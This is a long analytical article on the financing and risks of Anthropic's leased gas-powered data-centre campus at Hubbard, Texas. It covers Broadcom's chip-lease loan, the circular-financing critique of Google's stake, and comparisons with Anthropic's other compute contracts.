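When rent falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later, and the note can convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom will not provide any cash. Rijo found in the contract that the notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic breaches certain terms. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. At 9%, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years.

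This is expensive for a company with plenty of cash, and Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its listing. The loan is more useful as insurance against a weak year, but it would not help much in a real crisis. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some defaults could make much of the lease fall due at once, and that it could then make only limited use of the loan. In that case, Broadcom would demand payment just when Anthropic also had to pay the rent for Hubbard.

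The lease is about the right size for the April agreement. Its $125.2 billion comes to about $36 billion per gigawatt over InterCapital's 3.5 gigawatts, close to the price in the Apollo and Blackstone package. The comparison is rough because rent includes interest and the lessor's profit as well as the price of the chips. If Hubbard's chips cost the same per gigawatt, Anthropic would pay about $6.7 billion a year for them, about three times the $2.2 billion assumed earlier for the buildings and power.

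Tolomia's July account of Hubbard described a "dedicated vendor-financing arrangement" with Broadcom. This could well be the same lease and loan, though neither Reuters nor Rijo connects them to Hubbard by name. Broadcom may also bring in other lenders. Bloomberg reported in August that Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion of debt to fund chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone have described their first package as the start of a programme for over 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, and a later part of that programme could fund Hubbard's chips.

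### Is Google paying for its own sales?

Critics call deals like these circular financing, because a supplier gives money to a customer that uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose Google pays $1 billion for new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the $1 billion on Google's cloud. Google gets its cash back, still owns the shares, and can report $1 billion of cloud revenue. If the apparent growth persuades other investors to pay more for Anthropic shares, Google can also report a gain on its stake, even though no outside customer has paid for anything in this example.

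Google has to pay to buy and run the chips. If Anthropic succeeds, Google will have made a genuine sale and a profitable investment, but if Anthropic fails, Google will have given away computing in return for worthless shares. The objection is that the reported revenue looks the same in both cases until the failure happens.

Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, so the $10 billion that Google invested would cover about seven months. Those payments are only about 4% of Alphabet's total revenue, but they would be about a fifth of the revenue of Google's cloud business if it continued at its first-quarter 2026 rate of $20 billion a quarter (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

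Google may not have to invest any cash in Hubbard at the start. Its guarantee helps create space for more TPUs, and through its expected stake in the project it would receive part of Anthropic's rent as profit. This arrangement is harder to see in the accounts than a share purchase. Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Anthropic names Google, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's related-party sections cover voting shareholders, which leaves Google out.

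#### What Anthropic's customers pay

The best reply to this criticism is that Anthropic's customers now pay for its computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue rose from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, and its computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion.

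The criticism was much stronger in 2025, when computing cost 160% of Anthropic's revenue. The company could not have paid for it without investors' money, some of which came from Google. Anthropic reported a loss of $42 billion for the year, but Dina notes that $34 billion of it was an accounting charge.

Anthropic also still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's (2026) calculation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Anthropic had simply used Google's investment to pay its bills from Google, it would have spent much more of that money.

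Some of the revenue passes through Google, which resells Anthropic's models, as Amazon and Microsoft do (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). When an outside business pays for the service, the revenue is not circular, even if Google sends the bill. Google's purchases of Claude for its own staff and products are different, because they return some of Google's money to Anthropic. The amounts are unclear, but revenue on this scale is very unlikely to come mainly from suppliers buying Anthropic's models for their own use.

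The third-quarter results also show the limits of this reply. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges connected with its donation programme. Computing bought at short notice is considerably more expensive than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic was willing to pay the higher price, which suggests that it needs sites like Hubbard.

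Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Many of the payments are years away, and revenue has been growing quickly, but that growth has to continue for some time to cover them. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, acknowledged that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound into "very, very different outcomes". The current figures therefore show that customers can support today's computing, but not that they will support Hubbard in the 2030s.

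### A supplier that is also a rival

Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. If TPUs are scarce, Google has a reason to keep the best ones for itself, and as a supplier it can learn how much computing Anthropic plans to use. Google also makes money when a customer chooses Claude, because it owns shares in Anthropic and sells it computing, so it may have less reason to compete hard for that customer.

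Google also has good reasons to treat Anthropic well. Delaying Anthropic's chips would damage a stake worth up to $125 billion and a cloud contract worth $121.3 billion. Anthropic could move some work to other suppliers' chips, although rewriting software for them takes time. Google's lack of votes limits its formal influence over Anthropic, but Anthropic may still listen to Google because it depends on Google's chips.

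Hubbard changes Anthropic's dependence on Google but does not remove it. Chips in a building that Anthropic leases are harder for Google to divert than chips in Google's own cloud. But Anthropic would still rely on Google's chip designs, and on Google's credit to secure the site.

Broadcom's position raises a similar concern, though it does not compete with Anthropic in AI models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Broadcom's role as both chip supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing. Broadcom's prices determine how much Anthropic needs to borrow, and Broadcom earns interest on part of that borrowing.

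Competition authorities have examined Google's relationship with Anthropic, but their main findings came before the large chip agreements. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided not to open a full merger investigation because it did not believe Google had gained material influence over Anthropic. The same month, as part of a case about internet search, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments. It dropped that request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments.

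In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Anthropic's partnerships with its backers Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. They found that such deals can require an AI developer to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. They also warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies access to sensitive information. The study did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

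The British decision would be harder to reach now. Google still has no vote, but Anthropic has since committed to far more of Google's chips and cloud services, and Google has agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent. A regulator assessing Google's influence in 2026 would have to consider how many shares Google owns and also what Anthropic could do if Google refused to supply it.

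## The campus among Anthropic's other computing agreements

Anthropic has large computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and smaller ones with several data-centre companies, so it would not run out of computing if Google stopped supplying it. Hubbard would provide between 3% and 8% of the capacity Anthropic expects to have in 2028, depending on how much of the campus Nexus builds.

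### Three ways to get computing

The simplest way for Anthropic to get computing capacity is to rent it from a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the buildings and machines, arrange the electricity and replace broken chips. Anthropic pays them a profit margin for this and has limited control over what it gets. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that these suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It must pay at least $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, Sean reports. But it pays only as they deliver, so if a building is late, Anthropic has to wait for the capacity but doesn't pay rent on it in the meantime.

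Anthropic can also contract for a block of machines in another firm's data centre, as it has with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. This capacity can arrive very quickly if the machines are already running, as SpaceX's were, but slowly if the supplier still has to build. Nscale's contract lasts six years, while either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice.

At Hubbard, Anthropic is leasing the buildings and filling them with chips that it leases separately. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects this approach to bring "long-term economic advantages" and to take a growing share of its spending. Leasing this way gives Anthropic more control, but it has to wait for construction and sign longer contracts. Its 20-year contracts also include yearly price increases, according to Global Data Center Hub.

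Anthropic does not plan to run all of these buildings itself. It names Fluidstack in the prospectus as a provider of development and operations services. It is unclear whether Fluidstack or another company would operate Hubbard.

Three contracts give a rough idea of the difference in cost. Each figure is the contract's value divided by its length and its computing capacity in megawatts.

| What Anthropic pays for | Contract | Cost per megawatt per year |
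|---|---|---|
| Building, power, chips and operation | Nscale, West Virginia | $16.2 million |
| Building | TeraWulf, Kentucky | $2.4 million |
| Chips | Broadcom's TPU lease | $7.2 million |

Leasing the building and the chips separately comes to about $9.5 million, or perhaps $10 million with electricity. Nscale's price is about 60% higher, but the difference is not all savings. Nscale uses Nvidia chips, which may cost more and do more computing per megawatt, and it also bears the risk of building and running the site.

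At TeraWulf's rental rate, buildings for Hubbard's 940 megawatts of computing would cost about $2.2 billion a year. The same sum was assumed earlier to cover both the buildings and the power plant, so Anthropic may well be paying more.

### The main agreements

In the table, "signed" means a company has confirmed the contract in an announcement or filing, and "reported" means the terms are known only from press reports.

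| Date and partner | Status | Place | Capacity | Chips | Start | Who pays for construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 and April 2026, Google and Broadcom | Signed | Google's sites and others | Over 1 gigawatt, then about 3.5 | TPUs | 2026 and 2027 | Google at its own sites, landlords elsewhere |
| November 2025, Fluidstack | Signed | Texas and New York | Unclear | Probably TPUs | 2026 | Probably landlords and their lenders |
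| November 2025, Microsoft | Signed | Microsoft's sites | Up to 1 gigawatt | Nvidia | Unclear | Microsoft |
| March and July 2026, Nexus | Reported | Hubbard, Texas | 500 megawatts, later about 1.2 gigawatts | TPUs | Late 2027 | Nexus and its lenders |
| April 2026, Amazon | Signed | Amazon's sites | Up to 5 gigawatts | Trainium | Already in use | Amazon |
| May to October 2026, SpaceX | Signed | SpaceX's Colossus sites | Unclear | Nvidia | 2026 | SpaceX |
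| June 2026, more than a dozen landlords | Preliminary, reported | United States | Over 1 gigawatt | Possibly TPUs | Unclear | Probably the landlords |
| July 2026, TeraWulf | Signed | Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 megawatts | Probably TPUs | Second half of 2027 | TeraWulf and its lenders |
| July 2026, AMD | Reported | Unclear | Unclear | AMD | Unclear | Unclear |
| August 2026, Macquarie and GIC | Partnership signed, no leases announced | United States | None announced | Unclear | Unclear | The partnership's investors |
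| August 2026, Nscale | Signed, needs financing | West Virginia | 460 megawatts | Nvidia | Unclear | Nscale |
| By October 2026, Lambda | Signed, may end | Texas | 350 megawatts | Probably Nvidia | Unclear | Probably the landlord |

The table omits a deal with Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner in Texas, because the terms are unconfirmed. The AMD row is based on Tolomia's brief mention of an arrangement in July.

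Amazon's agreement is the largest of these apart from Google's. InterCapital reports that Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and that Amazon promised to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic. Of that investment, $20 billion depends on milestones. The arrangement resembles Google's and can be criticized as circular financing in the same way.

A signed agreement does not guarantee that the computing will be delivered. In *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, Deutscher (2026) reports that Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. According to the analyst Nick Patience, Nscale's $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic depends on financing that the company had not found by 19 November.

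The Lambda agreement looks even less secure. Patience reports that Anthropic may end the $34.9 billion contract because Lambda missed a deadline to lease the site. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia would hold the lease itself. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would depend on a landlord, Nvidia and Lambda, whereas at Hubbard it deals directly with its landlord.

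Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the commitments that suppliers or Anthropic can still get out of at $213.8 billion. Some depend on a supplier obtaining money, buildings or approvals, and others include a right to cancel. Hubbard fits the first description because Nexus still needs a permit for its turbines, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's total includes it.

### Was Hubbard one of the June leases?

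Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* summarises The Information's June 2026 report on more than a dozen preliminary leases totalling over a gigawatt. It does not name the sites.

Hubbard was probably not on the list, because The Information was describing preliminary agreements and the Financial Times had reported in March that Anthropic had already signed a lease there. Hubbard's size also fits the list poorly. At the load its power plant could support, its four leases would account for about 1.2 gigawatts, leaving little or nothing for the other landlords. Even at 500 megawatts, Hubbard would take about half the total. If its four leases were among 13 and the total was close to a gigawatt, the other nine would then average only about 55 megawatts.

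Some evidence suggests that the preliminary leases Anthropic was discussing in June may have included Hubbard. Anthropic was discussing a Google guarantee for those leases, and by late July reports described such a guarantee at Hubbard. Anthropic could have signed for a first phase in March and still been negotiating the larger one in June. It remains unclear whether the leases overlap, so adding the June gigawatt to Hubbard's capacity could count the same capacity twice.

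### Hubbard's share of the total

Anthropic's capacity was 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and should reach 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on reporting by The Information. These figures are the most useful for comparison because they cover Anthropic's whole supply.

The announced agreements for chips and cloud capacity give a second total of 11.3 gigawatts: 5 from Amazon, 4.5 from Google and Broadcom, 1 from Microsoft, 0.46 from Nscale and 0.35 from Lambda. This total leaves out SpaceX and AMD, whose capacity is unclear, so comparing Hubbard with it probably overstates the campus's importance.

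| Size of the Hubbard campus | Load | Share of 15 gigawatts | Share of 11.3 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March 2026 plan | 500 megawatts | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| The load that the four leases imply | 1,171 megawatts | 7.8% | 10.4% |

The larger load is an estimate of how much power the 1.6-gigawatt plant could reliably supply to the buildings, because the capacity in the leases is not public. If the 15 gigawatts includes only power that reaches the computers, it should be compared with Hubbard's 940 megawatts of computing, which is 6.3% of that total.

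Hubbard is large for a single site at either size. The 1.2-gigawatt version would have more capacity than Anthropic's Nscale and TeraWulf sites combined.

#### Counting the same megawatt twice

The 11.3-gigawatt total deliberately excludes Hubbard and the TeraWulf campus. The chips at Hubbard will probably come from the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom has agreed to supply, so adding Hubbard's capacity to the total would count the same computing twice.

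It is easy to count the same capacity more than once because different companies announce different parts of one project. The same megawatt at Fluidstack's site in Abernathy, Texas, could be counted in Google's chip agreement with Anthropic, the Apollo and Blackstone loan that pays for the chips, Fluidstack's lease and Google's rent guarantee. It might also be part of Anthropic's $50 billion Fluidstack programme.

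Dollar totals have the same problem. Global Data Center Hub notes that the measures in Anthropic's prospectus overlap and can't simply be added together. Forlini's total, from the first version, was $542–567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put it at up to $750 billion including chip leases. A week later, Anthropic gave its own figure of $895.4 billion.

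The amendment of 10 November raised Anthropic's compute commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic pays $2.2 billion a year for Hubbard for 15 years, the $33 billion total would be a little under 4% of those commitments.

Anthropic adopted this approach recently. Global Data Center Hub reports that the value of leases the company had signed but not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion six months later. These leases cover both equipment and buildings and begin between 2026 and 2028. In the same six months, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment of its own.

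### Hubbard compared with Anthropic's other dedicated sites

Anthropic's partnership with Macquarie and GIC, announced in August 2026, will operate through a new company, Theseus Infrastructure. Macquarie (2026) describes a plan to find new sites, at first mainly in the United States. Hubbard already had a developer and a tenant by then, so it is not one of the new sites. Dina (2026) points out that the partners gave no budget, capacity, locations or dates.

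| | Hubbard | Fluidstack's sites | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Gas plant on site, no grid connection | Mainly the public grid | Not announced |
| Owner | Nexus and its investors, perhaps including Google | Landlords such as TeraWulf and Cipher | Funds run by Macquarie, and GIC |
| Whom Anthropic pays | Nexus's project company | Usually Fluidstack | Theseus |
| Likely local costs | Exhaust, noise and heavy traffic | Grid upgrades, and noise from cooling | Depends on the sites |

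TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the venture at Abernathy, one of Fluidstack's sites, to investors led by Fluidstack, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf*. Fluidstack would then be both an owner and the company that rents computing to Anthropic.

Theseus's owners have plenty of money and experience with infrastructure, and they will supply most of the equity for each project. Nexus is a newcomer that has relied much more on borrowing, but it already has land, engines and a building under way. Theseus has not announced a site, and a campus it started from bare land in 2027 would be unlikely to open before Hubbard's first building.

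The TeraWulf campus in Kentucky suggests that an existing grid connection can help a campus open sooner. It is on the site of a former aluminium smelter, which already has power lines and fibre-optic cables, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026). TeraWulf expects to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and all 401 megawatts by early 2028. Anthropic signed the TeraWulf lease more than three months after its Hubbard lease was reported, yet the two sites should open at about the same time.

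Worland (2026) observes in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that there are few sites like that and that Anthropic is turning to gas for much of its expansion. Nscale's West Virginia campus will also make all of its own power.

### The pledge on electricity prices

Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any increase in US consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. The promise includes the cost of new grid equipment.

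A data centre on the public grid can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. The utility may build lines and substations for it and spread the cost over all its customers. The extra demand can also push up the wholesale price, because more expensive power plants have to run. A regulator can usually work out the first cost quite precisely, but to work out the second it has to estimate what prices would have been without the data centre.

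The pledge should cost Anthropic very little at Hubbard. The campus has no grid connection, so it needs no new public lines and buys no electricity in the Texas market. This design would protect residents even without the pledge.

The campus also adds to demand for gas. Running the full first phase at 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour would take roughly 250 million cubic feet a day. That is less than 1% of Texas's output of well over 30 billion, so one campus should not move the price much. But many other developers are also choosing gas. If together they raised its price by 10 cents per million Btu, a typical gas-fired power station would spend about 80 cents more on fuel for each megawatt-hour. A household using 14 megawatt-hours a year would then pay about $11 more a year if gas plants set the market price.

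The pledge probably would not cover that $11. Anthropic would have to accept that a gas-price increase counts, and somebody would have to calculate its share. The pledge also concerns electricity, so it would not help a household that heats with gas. It does not cover the main complaints of Hubbard's neighbours, which include noise, air pollution and water.

The pledge is separate from Anthropic's fuel costs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026), Anthropic bears these costs at some gas-powered sites and warns of pipeline bottlenecks there. If Hubbard is one of those sites, a rise in gas prices would cost Anthropic far more than any payment to households.

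The pledge would matter more if Nexus later asked for a grid connection. Texas law would already make the campus pay for connection studies, and the pledge should then cover any remaining effect on electricity bills. Hill County residents would have reason to ask for that in a contract, since a public promise is much harder to enforce.

### What a year's delay would do

The first two buildings make up half the campus, or about 585 megawatts. If they opened a year late, in late 2028 and early 2029, Anthropic would lose about 4% of the capacity it expects in 2028 and about a tenth of that year's growth.

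Anthropic could absorb a loss of that size. It has built software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it does not need any one site to keep its services running. But the loss would worsen its existing shortage of computing. Patience cites a Futurum survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

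The cost of the delay would depend on what Anthropic did instead. At Nscale's price, replacing 470 megawatts of computing for a year would cost about $7.6 billion. The same computing at Hubbard would cost roughly $4.6 billion, counting half the yearly rent, chip leases and fuel, so the delay would cost about $3 billion. It could easily cost more, because Nscale's price is for a six-year contract and short-term computing is more expensive.

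If Anthropic could not find a replacement, it would lose sales. It earns a little over $2 of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing, so the missing $4.6 billion of computing would correspond to around $10 billion of revenue. The ratio is an average that includes computing for research, so the loss in the first year could be quite different.

The worst outcome would be if the chips arrived on time but the buildings were late. Leasing TPUs for 470 megawatts would cost about $3.4 billion a year at Broadcom's price. Anthropic might move the chips to another building with liquid cooling, but only if it had an empty one.

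Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls Anthropic's OnePWR deal for Caterpillar generators the largest purchase of its kind by an AI company. Anthropic could not easily use those generators at Hubbard if the turbine permit came late, because they would need an air permit too, and adding them to the engines already approved could push the site into the slower federal review.

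A delay at Hubbard would be much more serious if SpaceX ended its agreements with Anthropic at the same time. SpaceX develops its own AI models and might want the chips back. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that SpaceX could give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on another, and that its capacity could be gone by the end of May. At full delivery Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, which is four times the estimated yearly cost of Hubbard.

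Hubbard could not fill that gap even if it opened on schedule, because its first building is not due until October 2027. But Anthropic would be counting on every new site to help it recover. Several of these sites, including Nscale's, depend on borrowing by young companies, so a bad year in the bond market could delay them all at once.

### What fixed rent would mean if demand fell

Anthropic's customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can leave its data centers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, but its own commitments are still far larger than theirs.

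Using less of Hubbard would save almost nothing. With the earlier assumptions, Anthropic's yearly bill for the full first phase looks like this:

| Billions of dollars a year | Campus fully used | Campus half used |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power plant | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chips | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Gas at $3 per million Btu | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Total | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Once Anthropic owes the rent at Hubbard, running the chips costs little beyond the gas. Halving their use would reduce the bill by about 1.5% and nearly double the cost of each calculation, so Hubbard is one of the last places Anthropic would want to switch off. In a mild slump, it would do better to give notice to SpaceX and stop making short-notice purchases of computing. Those contracts cost more, but Anthropic can cut them before it cuts Hubbard.

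A long slump would be harder to manage. The chip leases last five years, after which Anthropic could avoid most of the yearly cost by not replacing the chips, but it would still owe rent. If Hubbard's lease lasts 20 years and the annual rent starts at $2.2 billion and rises by 3% a year, it would reach about $3.9 billion in the final year. By then the buildings would be old and might not suit the chips in use.

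Anthropic has enough money to get through the early years. Worland reports that it raised about $81 billion in its November share offering. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares, so nearly all of the money should go to the company. Together with the cash Mowshowitz counted in October, that makes roughly $200 billion.

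Anthropic's commitments come to $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would collect about $288 billion by the end of 2030, leaving a gap of about $163 billion before it paid its staff. Its cash could just about cover that gap. If revenue instead fell by half, the gap would be over $300 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money before the end of the decade unless it could cancel contracts or raise more.

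Hubbard's lenders would therefore be unlikely to face a default in the first year or two after the campus opens. The risk is greater later, when about half of Anthropic's commitments are still unpaid and the first chips have worn out.

So far Anthropic has made the opposite mistake. It says in the prospectus that it has underestimated its computing needs and that demand has consistently exceeded its supply. That makes long leases easier to defend, because a company that leases too little capacity loses money by turning customers away. But Anthropic has only a few years' experience to go on, and it may be committing itself at Hubbard for 15 or 20.
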